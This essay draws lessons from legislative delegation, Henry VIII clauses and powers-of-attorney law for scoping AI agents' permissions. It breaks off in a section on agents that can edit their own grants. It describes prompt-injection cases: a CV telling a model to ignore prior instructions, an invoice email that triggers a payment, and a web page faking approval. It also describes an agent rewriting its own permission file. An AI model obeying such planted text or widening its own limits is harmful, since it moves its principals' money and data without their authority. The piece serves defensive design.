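# How narrowly to define an AI agent's permissions: lessons from the law of delegated power

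## Delegated power in law and in software

Delegation is when a person or body that holds a power authorises someone else to use it. A parliament delegates when it lets a minister make regulations, and so does a company when it lets an employee sign contracts. People now also give powers to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on someone's behalf using outside tools, such as an email account, a file store or a payment system. The party who gives the power is the delegator, and a person or public body that receives it is the delegate. The grant is everything the delegate or AI agent may do, along with any conditions. It can be set out in a statute, a power of attorney or a page of permission settings.

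Anyone who delegates power has to decide how wide the grant should be. The work does not get done if the grant is too narrow, and nobody can say afterwards whether a particular act fell inside it if it is too wide. Lawyers have worked on this problem through the rules on delegated legislation and computer scientists through the design of access controls, often using different words for much the same thing.

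### Why legislatures delegate

Parliaments delegate power because they do not have time to write every rule themselves. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied* (2021) quotes the committee's first report, from 1993, in which the committee said that Parliament could not scrutinise the growing mass of detail if all of it were in Acts, and could not pass a new Act each time a detail changed. The committee treated the need to delegate as settled and considered only which delegations were acceptable. In *The Legislative Process* (2018), the Lords Constitution Committee similarly accepted that delegated powers are reasonable for technical implementation, details that need frequent updating, and policies that have to work differently in different circumstances.

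The US Congress delegates for the same reasons, and Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, a legal reference text, describes two early justifications. In 1825 Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the legislature must settle important subjects itself but may let others "fill up the details" on lesser ones. In a later case about margarine, for example, Congress had made it an offence to sell the product in unmarked packages and left the Commissioner of Internal Revenue to choose the marks. The other justification concerns changing facts. Congress once provided that lapsed restrictions on British shipping would revive if the President found that France had stopped violating neutral commerce. The President only had to determine whether the condition Congress had written into the law was met.

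The statute that delegates the power is the enabling Act, which British parliamentarians also call the parent Act. Ministers usually exercise the power by making statutory instruments, which Parliament examines far less closely than bills. A bill passes through several stages in each House, including a line-by-line reading at which members can propose amendments. An instrument gets at most one debate in each House, and with very few exceptions neither House can amend it. They can reject it, but rarely do. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee counted six government defeats in the Lords since 1968, over five instruments.

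Because the later check is so weak, much depends on the wording of the enabling Act. Two kinds of wording draw most of the criticism. A skeleton bill gives ministers powers but leaves them to settle the policy later. A Henry VIII clause lets ministers amend or repeal an Act of Parliament by regulation, so a text that passed every stage in both Houses can change after one debate or none. The Constitution Committee found it hard to imagine when a skeleton bill would be acceptable, and would allow Henry VIII clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

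### Acts outside the grant

When a delegate goes beyond the grant, the act is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", and has no legal effect. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of The Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016) shows how a court reaches that conclusion. A schedule to a 2012 Act listed more than forty kinds of civil case eligible for legal aid. A Henry VIII clause in the same Act let the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, "vary or omit services" on that list. In 2013 the Lord Chancellor proposed to use the clause to introduce a residence test. With some exceptions, the test would have denied civil legal aid to anyone who was not lawfully resident in the UK or its territories when applying, or who had never lived there lawfully for twelve months in a row.

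The Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued that the clause did not authorise the order. Lord Neuberger, with whom the other six justices agreed, began with the ordinary meaning of the words. The order reduced the class of people who could receive the services, but it did not vary or omit any service. He then considered context and purpose. As Administrative Law Matters' *The Basics of Judicial Review of Secondary Legislation* (2016) explains, the surrounding provisions sorted cases by type of service, and the Act aimed to direct money according to the importance of the issue, the person's need for funds and the other help available, none of which depended on residence.

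The case was difficult. The Court of Appeal had decided it the other way, and Lord Neuberger accepted that the words could "just about extend" to the order as a matter of language. The court had to judge what Parliament meant by a power granted in four words, and courts make such judgments routinely.

### How an AI agent acts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic pattern, in which a user states a task in ordinary language and a model completes it by calling tools in a loop. Each tool call is a request to a system outside the model. For example, a user might ask for a text file containing a short account of an event, based on all the recent emails that mention it. The model would then search the mailbox, retrieve some messages and write to the disk through separate tool calls.

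The model cannot reach the mailbox directly. A surrounding program, the host, gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a phrase to search for in the inbox. The host reads this text and sends the request to the mail service with a token, a digital credential that shows what its holder may do. The service checks that the token is valid and covers that kind of request, then carries out the request or refuses it. The host passes the result back to the model, which proposes the next request.

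*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, and that another part of the system must decide whether to authorise it. The paper also notes that the user who asked, the model that chose the action, the host that holds the token and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A mail service, for example, may receive a valid token but no information about what the user wanted.

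### Least privilege

The standard rule for setting software permissions is least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for systems that many people share in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a program with few privileges can do less damage when it goes wrong and has fewer chances to interfere with other programs. They added that if someone suspects misuse of a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

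Their airline example shows that a narrow grant can not only limit damage but also send a decision to the person who ought to make it. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers the agent can name, but cannot print the full passenger list. The airline withholds that power so that a police request for the list has to go to a manager at the right level.

Least privilege depends on two companion rules from the same paper. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until somebody grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because people quickly notice a permission wrongly withheld, which stops their work, but may not notice one wrongly allowed during normal use. Under complete mediation, the system must check every access to every object, and designers should be skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check.

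A grant of permissions can include some that the task does not need (an over-grant) or leave out some that it does (an under-grant). Both are hard to avoid with AI agents, because the task is unknown until the user states it. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can work out the permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an AI agent in a web browser whose user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open one page and write in one box, and should have no access to the rest of GitLab or to the user's other browser sessions. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions.

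Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings, not as absolute rules. If a design violates one, that is a reason to look at the design again.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can also do harm with a permission it properly holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account, "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging notes, and one of them named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system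 let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, which were the customer who ran it and its own permission for the directory. The compiler could not indicate which one it was relying on for a given write. Its code was correct until the engineers added that permission. Their first repair let a program declare which of two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. Customers could then pass on only the access they already had.

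Least privilege would have reduced the loss but not fixed the fault. If the compiler had had permission for only the statistics file, the billing file would have survived, but a customer could still have named the statistics file and destroyed it. Hardy warns readers looking for another solution that the statistics file needs protection too.

With AI agents, the trick usually takes the form of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent will read and the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C compares this with SQL injection,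 an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by strictly separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation, because it handles all its input as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix.

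The practical advice is to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. The possible damage depends on the reach of the grant, meaning everything it permits, whether or not the task requires it. David C recommends using ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do, rather than relying on filters that look for malicious text. Surapani and colleagues agree. They accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but argue that it cannot guarantee obedience and leaves no record of a decision. In their example, a user asks an AI agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction to read-only access. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the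 payment.

### What "accountable" means

A grant of power is accountable when someone can trace each act to a person who granted the power, check it against what that person granted, and contest it afterwards. This working definition follows Surapani and colleagues, who require the same of every consequential action by an AI agent. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

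A court could review the residence test for legal aid because the draft order cited the sections of the Act on which the Lord Chancellor relied, the Act gave the court a standard for judging the order, and a charity could bring the challenge. US courts look for a similar standard, an "intelligible principle" in the statute, partly so that a judge can tell whether an official has stayed within the power granted.

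Delegated authority is harder to trace in software. Computer systems grant permissions to a "principal", which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the unit of accountability, so a log can attribute an act to a principal but to nothing more specific. If several AI agents share one key, or one of them borrows an employee's login, the log shows only the key or the employee, and nobody can tell from it which agent acted or for whom.

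### Checks before and after the act

Legal checks on delegated power mostly come after the delegate has used it, while software can block an act beforehand. A court normally compares a regulation with its enabling Act once the regulation exists and someone has complained. But some instruments need a vote in both Houses before a minister can make them, and the Public Law Project went to court before the residence test had reached Parliament. The government withdrew the draft after losing the first round, so the test never took effect. Under the negative procedure, however, a minister usually makes the instrument before showing it to Parliament, and it stays in force unless either House objects.

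A service that receives a tool call can refuse it before anything happens, but only for exceeding limits that its permissions can express. A typical permission to send email does not specify a recipient, subject or task, so the service cannot refuse a message because it is addressed to the wrong person. In the legal aid case, the Lord Chancellor's power might have read "edit Schedule 1" if it had been written as a software permission. The residence test was an edit to Schedule 1, so the system would have allowed it. The court stopped the test because judges could ask what "services" meant and what the Act was for.

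A court can declare a regulation void, but it can't unsend an email, and money that has left an account may be hard to recover. Surapani and colleagues criticize systems that only keep logs for the same reason, since logs help an auditor but don't stop an irreversible act. A delegator therefore does best to put into software every limit that software can express. The remaining limits need a person to approve the act in advance or review it later, when it may be too late to undo.

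A delegator who writes a grant for an AI agent makes decisions in roughly this order. The delegator first decides on the powers that must be granted expressly, and whether the AI agent may change its own rules or permissions. Next, the delegator writes the purpose and limits of the grant and turns them into a list of tools and OAuth scopes, the named permissions that most web services attach to tokens. The delegator restricts these to a single task where the software allows it. The delegator then sets the terms on which the AI agent may pass authority to another, which acts need a person's approval, when the grant ends and how to withdraw it early. Finally, the delegator reviews what the AI agent did and decides who answers for it.

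## Powers to grant only in express words

The delegator's first step is to list the powers that general words must not grant. Words such as "manage", "handle" and "regulate" describe almost anything a delegate might do, so a delegate who wants more power can often claim that they grant it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a statute that did not mention taxes gave the president the power to tax imports.

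### "Regulate" and "importation"

The statute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president declares a national emergency over an unusual foreign threat, the Act allows him, among other things, to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and relied on those two words to impose tariffs. The drug tariffs were 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. The deficit tariffs, which he called reciprocal, were at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, and higher for dozens of countries.

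He then changed the rates repeatedly. He raised the drug tariff on Chinese goods to 20% after a month. Less than a week after imposing the reciprocal tariffs, he raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%. The two tariffs together came to 145% on most Chinese goods. The government read the Act as allowing all of this, and any other rate on any product for any length of time. It also argued that no court could review the declaration of emergency on which the power depended.

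Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases. On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that the Act lists nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit", but never mentions tariffs or duties. He accepted that "regulate" has a very broad dictionary meaning, but the government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

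The government also argued that a president who may ban imports altogether must be able to do something milder, such as tax them. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue from importers at home.

### Why the six justices agreed

Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, the rule that a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. Roberts cited the government's claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and had helped to secure trade agreements that could be worth $15 trillion. The Court had applied the doctrine in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), where it held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules on student aid did not let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt. Roberts also noted that when Congress delegates its power over tariffs,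 it usually uses words such as "duty" and sets limits. One statute caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days, and others require an investigation or public hearings first.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the major questions doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the Act gave the same answer. The Act's nine verbs apply to eleven kinds of transaction, making 99 possible actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so she saw no reason to think "regulate importation" did. The part of Roberts's opinion on major questions is not binding because only three justices supported it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

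The major questions doctrine protects a drafter only when the power is extraordinary. Kagan's method can exclude small powers too, but it depends on the rest of the list. If one of the other 98 actions had raised revenue, her argument would have been much weaker.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He regarded tariffs as a traditional way to regulate imports, like quotas and embargoes. President Nixon had put a 10% tariff on almost all imports in 1971, and a court had upheld it under the same words in an earlier statute. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court had let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust" imports. Congress reused the word "regulate" a year later, and Kavanaugh thought that everyone involved would have understood it to include tariffs. He found it absurd that a president could block every import from China but could not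 charge a $1 tariff on one. He agreed that the tariffs were a major question, but thought that the text and history showed that Congress had clearly authorised them. He also thought that the major questions doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs.

The history is the strongest part of the dissent. The majority reasonably replied that one limited decision by a specialised lower court had not settled what "regulate" meant, but Congress could have prevented the argument in 1977 by adding a few words to include or exclude tariffs. The tariffs stayed in force until the ruling, more than a year after the first of them, because the lower courts had paused their own decisions. Kavanaugh warned that the government might have to refund billions of dollars, some of which importers had already passed on to their customers.

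### The babysitter and the payment card

Barrett and Gorsuch disagreed about why general words should not be read to grant large powers. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, Barrett imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought it was common sense that the instruction did not authorize this trip, even though the children presumably had fun. In her view, the major questions doctrine is a way of reading words in context, as any sensible listener would.

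Gorsuch replied in the tariff case that the trip does fit the ordinary meaning of the words. He argued that a separate norm about delegation rules it out, because someone who acts for another needs clear permission to do anything extraordinary. If one parent had said the same thing to the other, the trip might have been fine. Barrett answered that context can include such background norms, but she still objected to a rule that always demands precise words, because less obvious clues can sometimes show what the delegator meant.

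Suppose a manager gives an AI agent a company card and asks it to organise something fun for the team in June. The agent books twelve people into a hotel beside an amusement park for two nights. A capable model might well infer that the manager probably had a lunch in mind. But the right answer depends on information it may not have, such as the budget and what the team did last year. The babysitter, by contrast, knows the family and will have to face the parents on Sunday evening. The card issuer cannot help, because it sees only that the card is valid, not what the manager asked for.

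So the model's judgment is the only check on what "fun" covers before the money leaves the account. Prompt injection can defeat that check. The hotel's web page could include a false statement that the company has already approved the hotel's premium package, and nothing in the manager's request contradicts that.

Gorsuch's rule is much easier to put into software. The agent can research and propose anything, but it cannot buy anything unless the grant names buying. But applying the rule to every action would make the agent useless, because the manager would have to authorise each search and each draft. Barrett's approach suits those smaller steps, where a wrong guess does little harm. A delegator can therefore require express words for a short list of powers and leave the rest to a sensible reading of the request, as the law on powers of attorney already does.

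### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for them. A special power covers a particular matter, such as the sale of one house. A general power covers the delegator's affairs as a whole, and people often sign one in case they become unable to manage their own money.

Courts have long read these documents strictly, and Gorsuch collected examples. In *Attwood v. Munnings*, an English case from 1827, the delegate had power to do whatever the delegator "might or could do if personally acting". The court held that this power did not include accepting certain debts in the delegator's name, because no express words covered it. In 1841 another English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owner's credit, even to meet a sudden emergency. Barrett accepted that such cases show a background convention about delegation,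 but not that they bind the U.S. Supreme Court to a special rule for statutes.

Modern legislation has turned the convention into a list. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model law that US states can adopt with their own changes, and section 201 sets out the powers that need an express grant. In the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024), which enacts that section, a delegate needs express authority to:

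- create, change or end a trust that operates during the delegator's lifetime;
- make a gift;
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass shared property to the surviving owner;
- create or change a beneficiary designation, which settles who receives, for example, a life insurance payment;
- delegate the authority to someone else;
- give up the delegator's right to a survivor's pension;
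- use powers that the delegator holds on another person's behalf and is allowed to delegate;
- refuse property, such as an inheritance, or exercise a power to decide who receives someone else's property.

A document that lets the delegate do everything the delegator could do gives wide authority over ordinary matters, such as property, banking and taxes, but it confers none of these eight powers unless it names them. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) has a similar rule, though it also lets a judge grant the authority by order.

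Many of the listed acts give the delegator's property away or change who will receive it later. A delegate with only general authority may sell a house for its full value but may not give away even a small sum. In Utah, even a delegate with an express power to make gifts cannot use it for their own benefit, unless the document also allows that or the delegate is the delegator's spouse, ancestor or descendant.

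Lawyers call some of these "hot powers". In *Don't Get Burned*, an article on Colorado's version of the Act, Chamberlain (2023) warns that authority to make gifts or change beneficiaries may bring the delegator's assets into the delegate's taxable estate. A power can therefore cause problems even if the delegate never meant to use it.

The model Act comes with an optional form that makes these powers hard to grant by accident. The signer can grant authority over all the ordinary subjects by initialling a single line, but has to initial each dangerous power separately, below a warning about what these powers could do to the signer's property. A permission screen for an AI agent could copy this design, with one switch for all routine work and a separate switch for each power on the list.

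### A default-deny list for AI agents

A default-deny list names actions that the system refuses unless the grant expressly allows them. Such a list is useful even if the system already follows fail-safe defaults, because permissions often come in bundles and the list identifies the powers that must not be granted as part of one. For example, a delegator who connects an AI agent to a mailbox so that it can sort messages may also give it the power to delete them and to write to strangers.

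Gorsuch favoured a strict rule partly because Congress can hardly take back a power that a court has read into a statute, since the president can veto the repeal. That reason matters less for AI agents, because a delegator can usually withdraw a permission quickly. The better reason for a strict rule here is that an agent's action may be impossible to undo. The table shows how to grant permission for the five kinds of action where this risk stands out.

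| Power | General words that do not carry it | An express grant |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | "Look after our software" | Renew the three subscriptions listed here, for up to £200 each |
| Deleting | "Tidy the shared drive" | Delete files in the folder called Temporary |
| Sending outside the organisation | "Keep the client informed" | Email the weekly status report to the client's project manager |
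| Publishing | "Run the website" | Publish changes to the opening hours on the contact page |
| Creating credentials | "Set up the new employee" | Create one read-only account on the staff wiki |

An AI agent should need express permission to create credentials, because a new password or access key can keep working after the original grant ends, and someone else may use it. Creating credentials resembles delegating power, which also requires an express grant under the Utah Code. The next section covers an agent's power to change its own limits, which is even more dangerous.

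The delegator should define each item by its effect, not by the name of a tool. An AI agent with a web browser can pay by filling in a shop's order form, even if it has no payment tool. It can also destroy a document by overwriting it, publish a file by changing its sharing setting, or send information outside the organisation by inviting a stranger to a calendar event. In the tariff case, Kavanaugh accused Roberts of demanding "magic words". Gorsuch answered that "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff", because either phrase makes the power plain. An express grant for an AI agent likewise needs no fixed wording, as long as a reader can tell from it that money will leave the account.

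Urgency should not expand an agent's powers either. The mine manager could not borrow money even in an emergency, and Roberts rejected the argument that courts should read emergency statutes more generously. He pointed out that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 Act are still in effect, including one declared over forty years ago. The case for holding to the granted powers is stronger for an AI agent, because an attacker can use prompt injection to fake an emergency. An agent that faces a real one can report it and ask for the power it needs.

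A grant needs to limit a power as well as name it. Gorsuch described an 1857 Alabama case about the town of Cahaba, whose charter expressly allowed it to license liquor sales. The town set the fee at $1,000, and the court held that this amounted to a ban, which the charter had not authorised. Similarly, an AI agent with unlimited power to delete files could empty a whole drive, and one allowed to email clients could send each of them a thousand messages. The grants in the table therefore specify the files, the amount of money or the person.

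### The objection that "major" has no clear edge

Critics of the major questions doctrine can fairly say that nobody knows in advance which questions are major. In 2022, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring vaccination for 84 million workers because a general power to make workplaces safe did not clearly authorise it. The same year, it upheld a vaccination requirement for millions of healthcare workers under an equally general power to set safety standards for healthcare facilities, although that statute did not mention vaccines either. The cases can be distinguished, for example because states commonly required vaccination for healthcare workers, but an official who had only the statutes to go on would have struggled to predict both results.

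Even judges who accept the doctrine apply it differently. In the tariff case, Kavanaugh and Gorsuch used the same four clues: whether the claimed power was new, how earlier officials had read the statute, whether the subject fell within the official's usual work, and whether the wording was obscure. Kavanaugh thought all four favoured the President, while Gorsuch thought only one did. An AI agent told to ask before doing anything "major" or "significant" would have to make the same judgment.

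A written list avoids most of this dispute. Nobody has to decide whether a £40 payment is significant, because the list covers all payments. EU law tries to draw a comparable line in public law by reserving the "essential elements" of a subject for the legislature, a rule discussed in the section on purpose and limits.

The list has drawbacks. Like the President in Kavanaugh's $1 tariff example, an AI agent may be able to cancel an entire order but have to stop at a £1 delivery charge. Risk-based thresholds, discussed later with single-task grants, can remove some of these interruptions. The delegator may also need to settle doubtful cases, such as whether a refund counts as a payment, or whether a mailing list with one outside member counts as outside the organisation. These questions are narrower than whether something is major, and the delegator can answer them once, in writing, before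 the agent starts work.

Omissions are harder to deal with. The five items do not include accepting a contract, cancelling a booking or changing a price, any of which could do serious harm in some businesses. A hospital would want to add changes to patient records. Delegators should treat the list as a minimum and check each of the agent's tools for actions that nobody could reverse.

People can still dispute what express words mean, as they did after the tariff ruling. President Trump responded with new tariffs under the statute that caps the rate at 15% for 150 days and applies to "balance-of-payments deficits". The Congressional Research Service thought it unclear whether a trade deficit qualifies, and the government had earlier told a court that the two were conceptually distinct. But because Congress had named the power and limited it, the tariffs could not exceed those limits without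 a further Act, even if the President had misread the statute. Under his reading of "regulate", the rate on Chinese goods had reached 145% with no end date.

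## Powers to change the rules themselves

Limits on a delegate do little good if the delegate can rewrite them. If an AI agent has a £200 spending limit and permission to edit the file that sets the limit, it can raise the limit to £20,000. Henry VIII clauses pose the same problem in UK law, because they let ministers change Acts of Parliament that would otherwise bind them.

### How a Henry VIII clause works

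An ordinary enabling Act lets a minister add detail, such as the fee for a licence, without changing the Act's wording. A Henry VIII clause lets the minister make regulations that replace a subsection of an Act. Once the regulations take effect, courts and officials apply the new wording as part of the Act. Some of these clauses cover only the Act that contains them, while others cover earlier Acts too.

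Lord Dahrendorf, who chaired the Lords committee on delegated powers, traced the history of these clauses in a House of Lords debate (2003). The name "Henry VIII clause" refers to the Statute of Proclamations of 1539, which let Henry VIII make law by proclamation and lasted only until his death in 1547. The first modern clause appeared in the Local Government Act 1888. Parliament passed only nine between then and 1932, all limited in scope and most with an expiry date. In 1932 a committee under Lord Donoughmore used the nickname in a report on ministers' powers, though it thought the comparison of modern governments with Henry VIII "certainly far-fetched". By 1989 another peer, Lord Rippon, was complaining that ministers took such powers "almost as a matter of common form".

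### Why governments want these clauses

The usual reason for a Henry VIII clause is that a new Act makes parts of older Acts out of date. The Hansard Society's *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025) gives the example of the Welfare Reform Act 2012, which replaced several benefits with Universal Credit. Many older Acts still referred to the abolished benefits. Ministers used a Henry VIII clause to correct the references in 18 of them with one set of regulations. Parliament had already agreed to the policy, and few people would want it to spend time on 18 more bills.

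Lawyers call these consequential amendments, but ministers can use that label for substantive changes. The Illegal Migration Act 2023 barred asylum seekers who had arrived illegally from obtaining lawful immigration status. In 2024 ministers changed the date from which a different part of the Act applied, and then changed the date of the ban as a supposed consequence. According to the Hansard Society, this effectively lifted the ban on considering claims from a large group of people. Many of them must have welcomed the change, but ministers had removed a ban that Parliament enacted.

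Governments also seek these powers to save time. In October 2002 the government added a Henry VIII clause to an asylum bill at its last stage in the Lords. The clause would have let the Home Secretary make any provision "which he thinks necessary" in connection with the Act. Baroness Carnegy, a member of Lord Dahrendorf's committee, said the Home Office had not finished its work in time and wanted to complete the bill after it became law. Peers voted the clause out. The government then proposed a power to make "consequential or incidental provision", and Parliament accepted it. The new wording was still broad, but it let a court check whether a provision was in fact consequential or incidental, not just whether the minister thought it necessary.

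*Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (House of Lords, 2025) calls Henry VIII clauses "a departure from constitutional principle". The principle is that only Parliament can make or change an Act. The committee would allow a departure only if the government explains the specific purpose of the power and how ministers will use it. Speed and flexibility are not sufficient reasons. The committee also says ministers should not be able to amend definitions with significant implications unless the Act limits the power in some way.

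### "Serious" and "more than minor"

The Public Order Act 1986 lets a senior police officer impose conditions on a march or an assembly if, among other grounds, the officer reasonably believes it may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Organisers and participants who knowingly break a condition can face criminal charges. The 1986 Act did not define serious disruption.

In 2022 Parliament added examples of serious disruption, including a "significant delay" to the delivery of time-sensitive products and a "prolonged disruption" of access to essentials such as food, water or fuel. It also added a Henry VIII clause, which let the Home Secretary amend the examples by regulation to set out what serious disruption means, including by "defining any aspect" of it. The minister Victoria Atkins assured MPs examining the bill that the threshold for police action would be "clarified,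 not changed".

That autumn Just Stop Oil, a climate protest group, disrupted the M25 motorway and a major river crossing. In December police leaders asked the Prime Minister for a statutory definition. The government first tried to get one through Parliament by amending another public order bill. Under the amendments, disruption would in certain cases count as serious if it was "more than minor". The Lords rejected them on 7 February 2023, and the government did not ask the Commons to restore them.

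The Home Secretary then used the 2022 clause to make substantially the same change by regulation. Both Houses approved the draft, and the regulations took effect on 15 June 2023. They lowered the threshold for a delay to a delivery from "significant" to "more than minor". They also added a new example, covering physical obstruction that hindered everyday activities, such as making a journey, to a more than minor degree. The police could now impose conditions on a march because it might cause more than a minor delay to traffic.

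Liberty, a human rights organisation formally named the National Council for Civil Liberties, took the government to court, and the High Court quashed the regulations in May 2024. A new government came to power that summer and continued its predecessor's appeal.

### How the court read the power

In *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)* (2025), the Court of Appeal considered whether a power to define "serious disruption" allowed regulations to include anything more than minor. The Home Secretary's lawyers accepted that the power had limits, but argued that it allowed any definition the words could bear, since the natural question about serious disruption is how serious it has to be. On 2 May 2025 the court held that the regulations were ultra vires. Lord Justice Underhill, with the agreement of the other two judges, reasoned that "minor" suggests a low threshold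 and "serious" a high one, so no ordinary use of "serious" covers everything that is more than minor.

Underhill would have reached the same result even if the words could be read that broadly. He thought it unlikely that Parliament would let a minister alter the balance it had struck between the right to protest and the rights of everyone else, particularly when breaking a condition is a crime. He also relied on a special rule for reading Henry VIII clauses.

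The rule comes from older cases that the UK Supreme Court endorsed in the legal aid case. A power to modify an Act is exceptional, so courts should resolve any doubt about its scope "by a restrictive approach". The more general the wording, the more likely it is that a use within its literal meaning goes beyond what Parliament had in mind. But judges should not invent a doubt where the wording leaves little room for one. If the 2022 clause had expressly let the Home Secretary lower the threshold, Liberty's case would have been much harder. The ordinary meaning of "serious" was enough to settle the case, so the rule only supported the decision.

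The government's best argument was that Parliament had used the same definition in the Public Order Act 2023, which created new protest offences and treats some disruption as serious if it is more than minor. Underhill answered that Parliament can give a word an odd meaning in its own Act, but that this does not show it meant to let a minister give a word an odd meaning in another Act.

The Court of Appeal did allow the Home Secretary some freedom to define terms. The same regulations defined "community" as any group of people a march might affect, even if they neither lived nor worked nearby. The Public Law Project, which intervened to support Liberty, argued that this went too far. The court disagreed, because "community" can naturally mean such a group. The minister could therefore use the power to settle what an unclear word meant, but not to lower a threshold that Parliament had set.

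The earlier vote in the Lords did not decide the case. Liberty had based two further arguments on that background, and the High Court had rejected both. So a delegate who asks for something and is refused may still be able to get it through a power they already hold, if the wording is wide enough. The same can happen with an AI agent, so a manager who refuses a request should check whether the agent's existing permissions already allow the act.

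Liberty also lost its argument about consultation. Before drafting the change, the Home Office had sought comments from police bodies but not from anyone representing protesters. The High Court thought this unfair. The Court of Appeal held that the government has no general duty to consult before it legislates, and that these discussions were ordinary contact with the authorities that would use the powers, not a formal consultation. Protesters had no right to be consulted before the rules changed, so their legal protection depended on the wording of the clause.

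### Concessions outside the Immigration Rules

Ministers can sometimes change how rules work without amending the text. The UK's Immigration Rules set out who may enter and stay in the country. Changes to them go before Parliament and remain in force unless either House disapproves within 40 sitting days, as the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Earned Settlement* (2026) explains. But the Immigration Act 1971 lets the Home Secretary admit people who do not qualify under the Rules. The Home Office uses this power for whole groups as well as individuals, through what it calls published concessions.

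In March 2026 the Home Office deleted part of the Rules by mistake. That part let some travellers pass through the UK to another country without first applying for a transit visa. Officials noticed the mistake shortly before the deletion took effect. They let the deletion go ahead but restored the scheme in staff guidance, as a concession with no time limit. The Home Office said the scheme continued without interruption.

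In September the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Immigration Rules* criticised the power because the government could use it without even telling Parliament. The Home Office could not tell the committee how often this had happened because it does not record every concession, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Lords committee raises concerns over Home Secretary's power to change immigration rules*. The committee asked why, in this one area of law, a minister could undo legislative errors "effectively by decree". It also pointed to a 2012 UK Supreme Court judgment that limits the power. Under that judgment, how much flexibility a policy leaves for individual cases helps determine whether it is a rule that must go before Parliament.

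The Home Office has a reasonable defence. It corrected its mistake before any traveller was harmed, and it had used the same power to respond quickly to the war in Ukraine. It also told the committee that a concession cannot keep out anyone who has a right to enter. That makes concessions less dangerous to the people they affect than a Henry VIII clause, which can take rights away. The main harm is that the Rules stop being an accurate record. Someone who read only the Rules in April 2026 would have concluded that the transit scheme no longer existed.

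In October the minister, Lord Collins, agreed to notify Parliament of new concessions that apply to a group and to review existing ones. He acknowledged that Parliament has no specific mechanism to overturn them. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to notify Parliament of future immigration rules concessions* reports that the committee still found it "unsatisfactory" that Parliament could only press for changes. The committee wanted lasting concessions to go into the Rules, where the normal procedure would apply.

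### When an AI agent can change its own grant

An AI agent can hold the equivalent of a Henry VIII clause even if nobody meant to give it one. Suppose the list of tools an agent may use is in a file on the computer where it works, and the agent has general permission to edit files there. That permission also lets it edit the list, just as the permission given to Hardy's compiler let it write to the billing file.

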